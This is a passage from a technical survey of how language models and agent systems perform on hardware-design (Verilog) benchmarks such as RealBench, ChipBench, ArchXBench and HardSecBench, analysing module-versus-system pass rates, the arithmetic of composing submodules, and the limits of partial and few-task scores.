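Two Llama models and two small models trained for Verilog made syntax errors in every system they wrote. In all, 103 of the 724 system attempts had valid syntax, but all 103 behaved incorrectly.

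Several models made syntax errors less often on systems than on modules, even though the systems are much longer. One likely reason is that two of the four systems are the fairly short AES circuits, while two-thirds of the module tasks come from the processor. That can't be the whole explanation, because with five attempts per system, DeepSeek-V3 produced valid syntax 67.6% of the time on average. Those two systems could contribute at most 50%, so it must have written at least three of the four without syntax errors at least once.

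The same models rarely make syntax errors in short modules. All of GPT-4o's answers to VerilogEval's specification-to-RTL tasks were syntactically valid, compared with only 24.5% of its RealBench modules. Jin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes invented module headers that didn't match the specification. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which accuracy fell as modules gained ports and code. For modules longer than 750 lines, even ten attempts rarely produced valid syntax.

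### Modules that contain other modules

Jin and colleagues report that pass rates were on average 13.0 percentage points higher on tasks without submodules than on tasks with them. Their published percentages are possible only if the benchmark has 23 tasks without submodules and 37 with them. The table uses those counts to recover each model's results under formal checking.

| Model | Without submodules | With submodules | Difference |
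|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.7% | 6.8% | −6.1 points |
| o1-preview | 26.1% | 5.4% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.7% | 2.8% | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.8% | 4.7% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 2.6% | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o with diagrams | 22.8% | 4.7% | 18.1 |
| Average | 17.5% | 4.5% | 13.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo goes against the pattern. Without it, the average difference would be 16.8 points.

The type of circuit matters too. A combinational circuit, such as the adder, has no memory, while a sequential circuit stores values in registers. Some sequential circuits are state machines, which move between a fixed set of states, such as "waiting for a command" and "sending data". The next table shows averages across the same six models, with the number of tasks in brackets.

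| Circuit type | Without submodules | With submodules |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | 19.9% (12) | 5.7% (29) |
| Sequential, no state machine | 37.1% (4) | 0% (1) |
| Sequential, with state machine | 2.3% (7) | 0.1% (7) |

The fall from 37.1% to zero is the largest in the table, but it compares four tasks with a single one. The combinational row, with a gap of about 14 points, is better evidence. State machines were already so hard for these models that adding submodules could hardly lower the score.

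These comparisons don't isolate the difficulty of connecting modules, because tasks with submodules may also be longer, and the models generally did better on tasks with short specifications and short code. The main exceptions were the two AES lookup tables, which take 264 lines each but only map every input value to a fixed output. A cleaner test would have the models write the same circuit twice, once as a single module and once with part of it supplied as a submodule.

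### How much four tasks can show

For o1-preview, 8 passes in 60 attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of about 7% to 24%, which includes the scores of both versions of GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the tasks as independent, but forty of them come from one processor and share its conventions. A model that misunderstands one convention could fail many of those tasks.

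The system score is much less certain. Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of all systems similar to these. If four are chosen at random, the chance that it fails all of them is (1 − p)^4. This chance drops to 5% when

```text
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.527
```

At 95% confidence, four failures in four tasks are compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 53%. This limit is lower when a benchmark has more tasks and the model still fails them all.

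| Tasks, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

GPT-4-Turbo rarely wrote a correct module, so it is very unlikely that it could have built half of all such systems. The results on the four system tasks alone can't rule out that possibility.

Drawing 20 samples per task doesn't solve this problem. If a model always succeeds on half of all similar systems and never succeeds on the other half, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four benchmark systems come from the half it can't solve. It would then fail all 80 attempts, however many more were drawn. More samples show more precisely how a model does on these four systems, but they add no information about a fifth. The four tasks also may not be independent, because the AES encoder and decoder share three modules. With only three independent tasks, the limit would rise to 63%.

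The scores also can't rank the models, because all of them scored zero. This is a floor effect, in which tasks are so hard that weak and strong models get the same lowest score. DeepSeek-V3 wrote systems with valid syntax in 41.3% of attempts and GPT-4-Turbo in none, but both scored zero. A paired test such as McNemar's doesn't help, because no two models had different results on any system task.

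If RealBench combined its module and system tasks into a single score for all 64, o1-preview would score 12.5%, which would hide that it built no complete system. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code, reports the module and system scores separately.

### ChipBench and tasks of intermediate size

*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) avoids near-zero scores by setting less demanding tasks. Its Verilog tasks fall into three groups. Self-contained tasks ask for one module with no submodules, like those in VerilogEval but longer. Non-self-contained tasks ask for a top module and provide the descriptions and source code of the submodules it uses. Yu and colleagues ask only for the top module because every model failed when asked for the complete hierarchy. The remaining tasks are parts of open-source processors, such as branch predictors.

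The paper counts 44 modules, but its scores imply 30 self-contained tasks rather than 29. Later users of the benchmark count 45 tasks in all. The table shows average sizes and how many tasks each of two systems passed. The agent system MAGE used the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Group | Tasks | Lines | Cells | Submodules | MAGE passed | Claude Opus 4.5 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 30 | 47.8 | 323 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
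| Non-self-contained | 6 | 119.5 | 361 | 1.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Processor parts | 9 | 68.1 | 862 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

MAGE scored more than 95% on VerilogEval but 37.4% on ChipBench. The drop doesn't reflect task difficulty alone, because the VerilogEval score dates from 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2 existed. But the drop is still large when the model is the same on both benchmarks. GPT-4o scored about 65% on VerilogEval v2 and 10.4% on ChipBench.

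*ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which describes another agent system, attributes such drops to circuit size because ChipBench designs have 14 times as many cells as VerilogEval's. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The E203's core module adds four cells and is mostly wiring, while an AES lookup table has about 450 cells and is easy to write. Within ChipBench, MAGE passed half of the tasks with submodules and 40% of the smaller self-contained ones, but the first group has only six tasks, so this difference means little.

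The small groups also strongly affect the overall score, because Yu and colleagues average the three group percentages without weighting them by size. One non-self-contained task changes the score by 5.6 points, compared with 1.1 for a self-contained task. This can reverse the ranking of two models.

| Model | Published average | Tasks passed | Share of 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.3% | 11 | 24.4% |
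| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 12 | 26.7% |

For MAGE, the two methods happen to give similar scores, 37.4% and 37.8%. On the processor parts, four systems tied for the best score of 22.2%. That is two passes in nine tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 55%.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

RealBench's module scores have risen. In tests that Lyu and colleagues published in February 2026, GPT-5 averaged 16.0% in simulation over 20 samples per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.6%. MAGE with Claude 3.7 reached 21.6% with one run per task, and the team's own agent system, ChipV-RTL, reached 45.0%.

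The repeat tests also reversed one of the original findings. Jin and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, did worse in simulation than DeepSeek-V3, scoring 8.0% against V3's 12.8%. They suggested that reasoning models lose much of their advantage on complex designs. Lyu and colleagues tested newer versions of both models and found the opposite order, with R1 at 13.2% and V3 at 10.9%. GPT-4o scored 5.5% in the repeat tests, down from 10.9%, so differences in the test setup can halve a score on this benchmark.

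The appendix to *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* contains a diagram called the "system level result" of RealBench. It shows which modules in each circuit passed when tested separately, so it isn't a score on the four system tasks.

Agents can now build complete versions of at least some of these circuits, so the zeros of 2025 no longer describe what AI can build. *HINT* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a workflow in which GPT-5.3-Codex first writes an executable plan of the hardware, tests and repairs it, and only then writes the Verilog. The workflow produced an AES circuit and an SD card controller that passed RealBench's own tests. The controller took up slightly less area than the original, but its slowest path was about 40% slower. Both successes came after repeated repairs, and the paper doesn't report how often the workflow fails, so the results can't be converted into a pass@1.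 The code for both circuits has been public for years, so a model may have seen it in training.

Cheng and colleagues left out the complete E203 processor because RealBench's test for it sends only short input signals and never runs a program. This weakness would make a future pass less convincing, but it doesn't explain the earlier failures, since more designs pass an easy test.

ChipBench has changed even more. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent systems in November and left out two of the 45 tasks. One had a checker that disagreed with its own reference, and the other had a syntax error in its testbench. Two months earlier, *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026) tested MAGE and its own workflow on all 45. Scores with a decimal are averages of three runs.

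| Test | System | Model | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, January | MAGE | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17 of 45 | 37.8% |
| Müller and colleagues, September | MAGE | Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 of 45 | 31.1% |
| Müller and colleagues, September | Their own workflow | Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 of 45 | 31.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, November | MAGE | Kimi K3 | 27.0 of 43 | 62.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, November | ACE-RTL, modified | Kimi K3 | 34.3 of 43 | 79.8% |
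| Wang and colleagues, November | ChipArc | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.7 of 43 | 78.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, November | ChipArc | Kimi K3 | 38.3 of 43 | 89.1% |

MAGE's low score in September is weak evidence about Claude Sonnet 5's ability, because MAGE stopped with an error on 21 of the 45 tasks. It passed 14 of the 24 that it finished. The workflow by Müller and colleagues did not have this problem and passed 89.1% of VerilogEval v2 and 31.1% of ChipBench with the same model, so ChipBench was still much harder for that system.

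The systems in the November tests could run the official testbench during an attempt and revise their designs. ChipArc ran it about eight times for every task it solved with Kimi K3. Its 89.1% therefore can't be compared with the pass@1 of a model that writes one answer without feedback, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 30.7%. The surrounding software made a large difference even without a newer model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ChipArc solved about twice as many tasks as MAGE had in January.

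Most of these passes appear to be sound. Wang and colleagues took 39 designs that had passed ChipBench in an earlier run, compared them with the reference designs, and found that one was wrong. It was meant to recognize a sequence of bits but ignored the first bit after a reset. They also introduced small faults into the reference designs, and the testbenches caught 93% of those that changed the circuit's behaviour. For one processor module, a set of control registers, the testbench caught only 35%. No system in the November tests solved that task, so its weak testbench didn't inflate any of their scores.

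## Seven hardware designs and the arithmetic of composition

A language model that usually writes correct modules can still fail on most large systems, because one faulty module can break the whole. Suppose a system needs m modules, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is p^m. The model also has to connect them correctly. If it does so with probability q when every module is right, then

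```text
chance that the system works = q · p^m
```

The table uses p = 0.9 and, as an example, q = 0.8.

| Modules | All modules right | System works | Module pass rate needed for all to be right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 47.2% | 87.1% |
| 15 | 20.6% | 16.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 98.6% |

Small gains on modules can therefore make a large difference to systems. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles the chance that all 15 modules are right, from 20.6% to 46.3%.

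The best model in RealBench's original tests, o1-preview, passed 13.3% of the module tasks, and the complete circuits have 14.5 submodules on average. By the same formula, the chance of getting 15 modules right at that rate is less than one in ten trillion. The model would therefore be expected to fail every system task even if it could connect correct modules, so its score of zero on those tasks doesn't show whether it could.

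Failures to combine correct parts also occur outside hardware. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures a "compositionality gap" on short tasks with words and numbers. The gap is the share of examples where a model gets each of two steps right separately but gives the wrong answer when asked to do both at once.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the modules' pass rates requires two assumptions, which *Odds Law* (2026) states for any process made of stages. The whole must be correct exactly when every part is correct, and errors in different parts must be independent. Without independence, the pass rates give only a range:

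```text
1 − (sum of the parts' failure rates)  ≤  chance that all parts are right  ≤  lowest pass rate of any part
```

The chance that every module passes is lowest when no two modules fail in the same attempt, and highest when their failures coincide as much as possible. For five modules that each have a 90% pass rate, the range is 50% to 90%. For 15 such modules it is 0% to 90%, so the module scores alone are of very little use for predicting the system's pass rate.

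Shared misunderstandings move the result towards the top of the range. Suppose that in 10% of attempts a model misreads a convention used throughout the specification, and that it makes no other mistakes. Either all 15 modules fail or none do, so the complete set is right 90% of the time, compared with 21% if each module failed independently at the same rate.

When difficulty varies, raising the average module pass rate to the power of the number of modules can overestimate or underestimate the chance that a whole system passes. If four modules always pass and a fifth passes half the time, the average is 90%, but the chance that all five pass is 50%, below the 59% given by 0.9^5. Differences between systems have the opposite effect. Suppose every module always passes in half of all systems, and each module has an 80% chance of passing in the other half. The average is again 90%, but the average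 chance that all 15 modules pass is 52%, above the 21% given by 0.9^15.

The pseudocode experiments of Kulal and colleagues fit the second pattern. The formula, applied to their model's accuracy on single lines and the average program length, gives an 8–13% chance of getting every line right, but the actual figure on unseen problems was 18.2%. Programs varied in length and difficulty, and both kinds of variation raise the average success rate.

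A test of the whole system may also miss faults in its modules. For example, an adder that is wrong only for large sums would fail a thorough test of the adder alone, but a system that uses it only for small sums could still pass.

Finally, the formula assumes a single attempt with no repair. If every module has a reliable test, the model can retry only the modules that fail. One independent retry per failed module raises p from 0.90 to 0.99 and the chance of getting all 15 modules right from 21% to 86%. Retrying the complete set instead raises that chance only to 37%.

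### Chains of instructions

In 2021, Chen and colleagues measured how adding steps to a programming task affects a model's pass rate. They wrote 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained several of them in a function's description. Each added operation cut the largest Codex model's pass rate by a factor of roughly 2 to 3. At that rate, four more operations would cut it by a factor of 16 to 81. Chen and colleagues argue that a human programmer who can implement a chain of two operations should be able to implement a chain of any length.

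The formula p^m predicts a constant factor for each step, and here p would be between about 1/3 and 1/2. But the result doesn't show that Codex would fail that often on each operation alone, because an operation may become harder when the description contains others.

Later models still struggle to satisfy several requirements at once. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the advanced models scored below 50 when they had to follow every instruction in a coding task with three or more.

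Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the multiplication directly in *When Instructions Multiply*. Their coding benchmark attaches as many as six style rules, such as a maximum line length or a required licence notice, to short Python problems, and a second benchmark attaches as many as ten rules to writing tasks. They predicted how often each of six models would follow every rule by multiplying its success rates for the separate rules. They measured those rates both with each rule given alone and with all the rules given together.

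| Task | Average error using rates measured alone | Average error using rates measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Code with six rules | 31 points | 1 point |
| Writing with ten rules | 34 points | 2 points |

Multiplying the rates for each rule predicted the result well when the rates came from the full task, and badly when they came from isolated rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the maximum line length 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. The licence notice may be part of the reason, since a model that copies it unchanged could break the limit. Some of the accuracy in the last column is automatic, because if a model follows one rule only 2% of the time, both the prediction and the true result must be 2% or less.

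The extra rules barely changed how often the programs passed their functional tests, so these results may not carry over to circuits. But they give a reason to doubt any forecast made by raising a module pass rate from a benchmark like VerilogEval to the power of m, because that rate comes from modules written on their own.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva tested 14 models on writing tasks with up to 12 constraints. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.017. The success rate fell exponentially at first but then levelled off at about 16%, whereas p^m would keep falling towards zero.

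When models selected objects in images, by contrast, the correlation between failures was 0.89, and models that perceived the scene accurately did almost as well when constraints were added. A model that misread the picture tended to fail several constraints together. Misreading a hardware specification could have the same effect, but the experiments didn't include circuits.

### Seven designs and their 29 submodules

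In August 2026, Yin and colleagues published a test that scores both complete circuits and their parts. The seven designs are:

- a beamformer, which combines signals from several antennas
- a unit for OFDM, a method of radio transmission
- an image matcher
- an accelerator for a convolutional neural network (CNN)
- a systolic array, a grid of connected arithmetic units
- a vector unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers
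- a RISC-V processor

The versions that passed have between 514 and 1,709 lines of code. They average 1.4 million cells, but two very large designs account for most of that, and the median is 58,000. Yin and colleagues turned 29 submodules of these designs into separate tasks and wrote testbenches by hand for all the submodules and systems.

The three systems compared all used GPT-5.4. *Rome was Not Built in a Single Step* (Nakkab, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, ROME, which designs circuits in stages. It lists the submodules, writes them one at a time and then writes a top module to connect them. If the user supplies a test for a submodule, ROME runs it and returns any errors to the model. Without a test, ROME keeps the first version of the submodule.

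The second was MAGE, which had passed 17 of ChipBench's 45 tasks with another model. *MAGE* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one agent writes a testbench and another writes the design. A third decides whether the testbench caused a failure, and a fourth debugs the most promising designs. No step divides a circuit into hardware modules.

The third was Yin and colleagues' own framework, which writes two plans before any Verilog. The Architectural Sketch lists the modules, their ports and the connections between them. The Operational Specification describes what each module does and when it accepts inputs and produces outputs. The framework also writes a software version of each module and uses it to check the circuit's outputs. It tests and repairs every submodule before building the top module.

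This framework passed all 29 submodules and all seven systems. The table shows the results for ROME and MAGE.

| Design | Submodules | ROME: submodules passed | ROME: system | MAGE: submodules passed | MAGE: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamformer | 5 | 3 | Failed | 5 | Failed |
| CNN accelerator | 5 | 2 | Failed | 2 | Passed |
| Image matcher | 4 | 4 | Failed | 4 | Failed |
| OFDM unit | 5 | 3 | Failed | 4 | Failed |
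| Systolic array | 4 | 2 | Failed | 2 | Failed |
| RISC-V processor | 4 | 2 | Failed | 2 | Failed |
| Vector unit | 2 | 0 | Failed | 0 | Failed |
| Total | 29 | 16 | 0 of 7 | 19 | 1 of 7 |

The overall submodule pass rate is 55% for ROME and 66% for MAGE. Three designs have five submodules, three have four and one has two, so the formula without an integration factor predicts

```text
expected number of working systems = 3p^5 + 3p^4 + p^2
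```

This gives 0.7 for ROME and 1.3 for MAGE, close to the actual results of 0 and 1, but with only seven designs, that is weak evidence for the formula. Even if the formula were exactly right, ROME would have had a 44% chance of passing none of the designs.

The predictions for individual designs are poor. The vector unit has only two submodules, so the formula gives MAGE a 43% chance of building it, the highest chance for any design, but MAGE failed both submodules and the system. The vector unit is also the longest design, at 1,709 lines, so the number of submodules was a poor measure of the amount of work.

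MAGE passed every submodule in only two designs, the beamformer and the image matcher, but failed both systems. The only system it passed was the CNN accelerator, for which it had passed just two of the five submodules.

### How a system can pass when its submodules fail

The submodule and system tasks were separate, so MAGE could write the whole CNN accelerator as one piece, without dividing it into the five submodules or reusing the ones it had already written.

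Some steps are easier to write as part of a one-piece design than as separate modules. ReLU, one of the five submodules, replaces negative numbers with zero. Inside a larger block of code, this can take a single expression, but a separate module also needs ports of the right width and flags that show when its input and output are valid. Flatten, another submodule, rearranges the data into a list. In a one-piece design, the next step could instead read the same data in a different order.

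A one-piece design also has fewer decisions that must agree with each other. Suppose the specification doesn't say whether the first number in a group goes in the lowest or the highest position, and suppose a model chooses each order half the time and makes no other mistakes. Either order works if the whole design uses it, because the choice affects only signals inside the circuit.

| How the model writes the design | Result |
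|---|---|
| Five separate tasks, each with a test that expects one particular order | 2.5 of 5 pass on average |
| Five modules with separate choices, then joined | All agree 1 time in 16 |
| One piece, with the order chosen once | Always works |

In this example p is 0.5, so p^5 is about 3%, even though the one-piece design always works. Yin and colleagues don't report what was wrong with MAGE's three failed CNN submodules, so the example shows only one way the result could have arisen. The accelerator may also have been the easiest design, since their framework built it in the shortest time and with the fewest tokens. They also call it the simplest by lines of code, but three other designs are shorter by their own figures.

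The beamformer's failure isn't necessarily an integration error either. MAGE may have made a mistake in code that it got right in the shorter submodule tasks, or its own testbench may have been wrong and misled the debugging. ROME's failure on the image matcher is a clearer case, because ROME does build a system from submodules and had passed all four of them as separate tasks. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to how ROME joined the submodules.

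### Removing parts of the framework

To find out which parts of their framework mattered, Yin and colleagues removed its two plans one at a time. They also gave GPT-5.4 the same inputs without the framework and had it either generate complete designs until one passed or generate one design and then repair it.

| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Systems passed | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated generation | 1 of 7 | CNN accelerator |
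| One generation, then repair | 2 of 7 | CNN accelerator, systolic array |
| Framework without the Operational Specification | 2 of 7 | CNN accelerator, systolic array |
| Framework without the Architectural Sketch | 5 of 7 | All except the OFDM unit and vector unit |
| Full framework | 7 of 7 | All |

Each direct method made at least 25 model calls and spent at least $1.30 before stopping. The full framework never used more than 22 calls or $1.22, so a larger budget doesn't explain its advantage.

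The repeated-generation result also puts an upper bound on pass@1. By the calculation used for RealBench's four failed systems, 25 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%, so GPT-5.4's chance of building any given one of the six failed designs in a single attempt was probably below that.

Without the Architectural Sketch, the framework wrote each design as a single module, and five of the seven still passed after at most ten rounds of debugging. Without the Operational Specification, it still divided the designs into modules, but only two passed. A precise description of the circuit's behaviour therefore helped more than dividing the circuit into modules. Part of that benefit may come from better tests, because the framework also uses the Operational Specification to build its testbenches.

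*ChipCraftBrain*, a paper from the company ChipCraftX, found that dividing the design mattered more. The company's system could not generate a complete RISC-V system-on-chip in one piece. When it split the design into eight modules, all eight passed lint, an automatic check that examines code without running it. Lint doesn't show that a module behaves correctly, but the company also tested the design on a programmable chip.

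Yin and colleagues tested the debugging method separately, using GPT-5. Their full method records selected signals inside the circuit and keeps a history of earlier repairs. A simpler version returns only the faulty code and the mismatched outputs. With the simpler version, 26 of 29 submodules and four of seven systems passed. The formula predicts that 4.5 systems would pass, again close to the actual number.

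Two of the three failed systems had faulty submodules. The third, the systolic array, had four correct submodules but still failed after ten rounds of debugging the top module. Because the framework builds each system from submodules that it has already tested, these results give a rough estimate of q. Four of the five designs with a full set of correct submodules worked as systems, so the estimate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 38% to 96%. With the full debugging method, all seven designs worked.

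### How far the seven results go

Yin and colleagues developed the framework, chose the designs and wrote the final testbenches. They may have adjusted the framework while working on the same seven designs, in which case it would probably do worse on new ones. The score also depends on the language model, as the framework passed six designs with Claude Opus 4.6 and five with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The results give one outcome for each design and method, so they don't show how often a second run would have the same outcome. Earlier tests of ROME suggest that repeated runs can differ a lot. Nakkab and colleagues ran it ten times on each design. GPT-4 built a small systolic array in five of the ten runs when people supplied the list of submodules, and in one of ten when it chose the submodules itself.

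The gap between the framework and MAGE is still large. The framework passed six systems that MAGE failed, and MAGE passed none that the framework failed. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. But the test can't correct for a choice of designs that favors one method.

### Integration errors in other studies

*GRADE-RTL* (2026) checks generated designs in stages and found that models differed most after the code compiled. Many of the failures came at elaboration, when a tool assembles the full hierarchy from the modules and their connections, or in a check for missing logic. The study used one controlled attempt per model and design, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between attempts.

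In *HSCO-Bench* (2026), agents design both hardware and software for a complete chip. Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote testbenches that didn't match the ports of its own circuits, and it often failed to update hardware device IDs. MiniMax-M2.5 repeatedly left out the standard registers that other parts of the chip use to communicate with a circuit.

Modules can also interpret the same signal differently. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) describes generated processor modules that used different numerical codes for the same instructions. For example, one module might send 3 for "add" while another decodes it as "subtract". Each could pass a test based on its own list of codes. The fix was a shared file that gave every module the same list, much as the Architectural Sketch gives them the same ports and connections.

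Connecting modules isn't always the hardest part. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a C program that already computes the right answers. The system divides the program by its functions, writes a hardware module for each one and checks that the module is formally equivalent to its function before moving on to the modules that depend on it. Over 20 runs of each task, top modules passed on the first attempt more often, on average, than the modules below them.

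The C program already defined how the functions fit together, and GPT-5 wrote each top module with verified submodules available. The designs were arithmetic units, such as 16-bit floating-point adders, and Li and colleagues left complex control logic for later work. The first-attempt pass rate of a top module built this way estimates q, and in these designs it was higher than the average p.

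## ArchXBench, HardSecBench and scores for parts of a design

When every model fails on every complete system, as in RealBench's original tests, pass@1 can't show which model came closest. A partial score, such as the share of tests passed or requirements met, gives credit for what works in a failed design. It can distinguish between failed designs, but it doesn't always show how far each one is from working.

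### ArchXBench's pairs of numbers

*ArchXBench* (Purini, Garg and colleagues, August 2025) tested four language models on designing 51 circuits, grouped into six levels of rising complexity. Level 1 contains adders and multipliers. Level 2 has pipelined versions, which use registers to split a calculation into stages so that a new calculation can start before the previous one finishes. Level 3 covers floating-point arithmetic and iterative algorithms, Level 4 covers signal processing, and Level 5 covers image processing and matrix multiplication. Level 6 has complete subsystems, such as AES encryption cores. Each model wrote five samples per design without feedback.

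Each model's result on a design pairs the number of its five samples that compiled with the percentage of the testbench that the best one passed. OpenAI's o4-mini-high got (4, 31) on a pipelined floating-point adder, meaning four samples compiled and the best passed 31% of the tests. An F marks a complete failure.

The pair shows whether any of the five samples worked, but it doesn't determine pass@1. A result of (4, 100) means that between one and four samples passed every test, so pass@1 could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. In places, Purini and colleagues treat the first number as a count of working designs, which would determine pass@1 but contradicts their own definition. The second number is the best score among the five attempts, so it is usually higher than the average score.

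The table counts the designs for which at least one sample passed the whole testbench.

| Level | Designs | o4-mini-high | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 23 | 21 | 15 | 14 |

The paper's abstract reports weaker performance than the detailed results do. It credits o4-mini-high with 16 of 30 designs in the first three levels, compared with 23 of 29 in the detailed results, and describes all models as failing from Level 4 onward. The count may be lower because Purini and colleagues also rejected working designs that did not use the requested architecture.

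Claude Sonnet 4's three successes above Level 3 were a pipelined floating-point adder, a pipelined floating-point multiplier and an AES encryption core. AES is so common online that the model may have relied on memorized examples. No model produced a working Dadda multiplier, a less common circuit from Level 1.

Partial scores didn't help much on the hardest designs because they had a floor effect too. All four models got an F on at least 17 of the 22 designs in Levels 4 to 6. On a matrix multiplier, all four got 50%, mostly by passing simplified tests, such as multiplying by an identity matrix. That leaves the other matrix unchanged, so a circuit that just copied its input could pass those tests.

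These results are from 2025, and newer systems can do more. None of the four models could build a 16-point Fourier transform (FFT) circuit from its specification. But in ChiProgramBench, GPT-6-Astra worked out a 1,024-point FFT from the behaviour of its pins, and its design passed all 101 hidden test cases. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) describes existing RTL benchmarks as too easy for the latest agent systems, although these systems still struggle with whole projects.

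### HardSecBench and pass@k for each requirement

*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether models add security protections without being asked. The benchmark has 924 tasks, 599 in Verilog and 325 in C. The model sees only a task's functional requirements, but the benchmark also checks its code against a hidden list of security requirements. For example, a model might design a register that locks after its first write but fail to apply the lock to a second route through which other parts of the chip can change it.

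Each requirement has its own test, and there are 4,425 tests in total. The score applies the usual pass@k estimator to every requirement separately and then averages over all of them:

```text
R@k = average over requirements of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here n is the number of samples per task and c is the number that meet a given requirement. Functional and security requirements get separate scores. Every requirement counts equally, so a task with ten requirements has five times the weight of a task with two.

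Suppose a model writes four versions of a counter, and each version gets one thing wrong.

| Sample | Clears on reset | Counts up | Pauses when told to | Returns to 0 after 9 | Meets all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For every requirement, n = 4 and c = 3, so R@1 is 75% and R@2 is 1 − C(1, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1 − 0/6, or 100%. Ordinary pass@2 is zero because none of the four counters meets every requirement. With k above 1, different samples can satisfy different requirements, but a chip needs one design that satisfies them all.

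R@1 is easier to interpret because it is the share of requirements that an average attempt meets, but it gives only a range for the share of attempts that meet every requirement. Claude Opus 4.5 met 97.1% of functional requirements after a round of repairs guided by feedback. If a task had five requirements and the model met each at that rate, it would meet all five in 86% to 97% of attempts, depending on how often the failures coincided.

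After these repairs, functional R@5 was between 98.0% and 99.3% for all 18 models tested. The same models' pass@1 scores on VerilogEval v2 ranged from 37% to 86%, so functional R@5 doesn't reflect the large differences between them. Feedback explains much of the narrow range, since functional R@1 ranged from 74% to 94% without it. The tests also miss some mistakes, catching on average 70.2% of the faults that Chen, Shuai and colleagues deliberately introduced into the reference designs.

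Claude Opus 4.5 met 42.9% of the security requirements at k = 1 and 45.7% at k = 5. If it had met each requirement with 42.9% probability, five independent attempts would have raised the score to 94%. The model must therefore leave out many of the same protections every time, so more samples won't fix the problem. Naming the relevant kinds of vulnerability in the prompt helped several of the stronger models much more than extra samples did.

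### Why researchers use partial scores

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) scored models on programming problems by "strict accuracy", the share of problems for which a program passes every test, and "test case average", the average share of tests passed. GPT-Neo had a strict accuracy of 1.12% and a test case average of 10.15%. On the hardest problems, every model had a strict accuracy of 0.00%, but the test case average rose from 4.37% for the smallest GPT-2 model to 6.54% for GPT-Neo. The paper argued that strict accuracy could hide improvements in weak models, but that it might be the only score needed once models became good enough.

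Low pass rates also make comparisons noisy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to unfamiliar software projects, with five runs per change. Qwen 3.8 Max got full credit in only 5 of 500 runs, so one more success would have raised its full-credit rate by a fifth. Its average partial score was 33.5%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 37%. The four weakest models got full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, too few to separate them reliably. Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three on partial score, at 40.0%.

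Partial scores don't always reduce the noise by much. In ChiProgramBench's black-box setting, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three attempts at the FFT circuit passed 0, 101 and 83 of the 101 test cases. The share of cases passed averages 61%, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. Scored as pass or fail, the attempts average 33%, with a standard deviation of 58 points. The partial score does, however, separate the attempt that passed 83 cases from the one that passed none.

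A breakdown of the results can also show an engineer where to start looking for a fault, which a single percentage would not. Purini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a matrix multiplier in C before translating it into Verilog, and the resulting circuit got every row of the answer right except the last.

### Why a share of tests can mislead

Chen and colleagues chose not to use the share of tests passed when they evaluated Codex on APPS in 2021. They thought the APPS paper had reported it only to reduce variance, because strict accuracy was so low.

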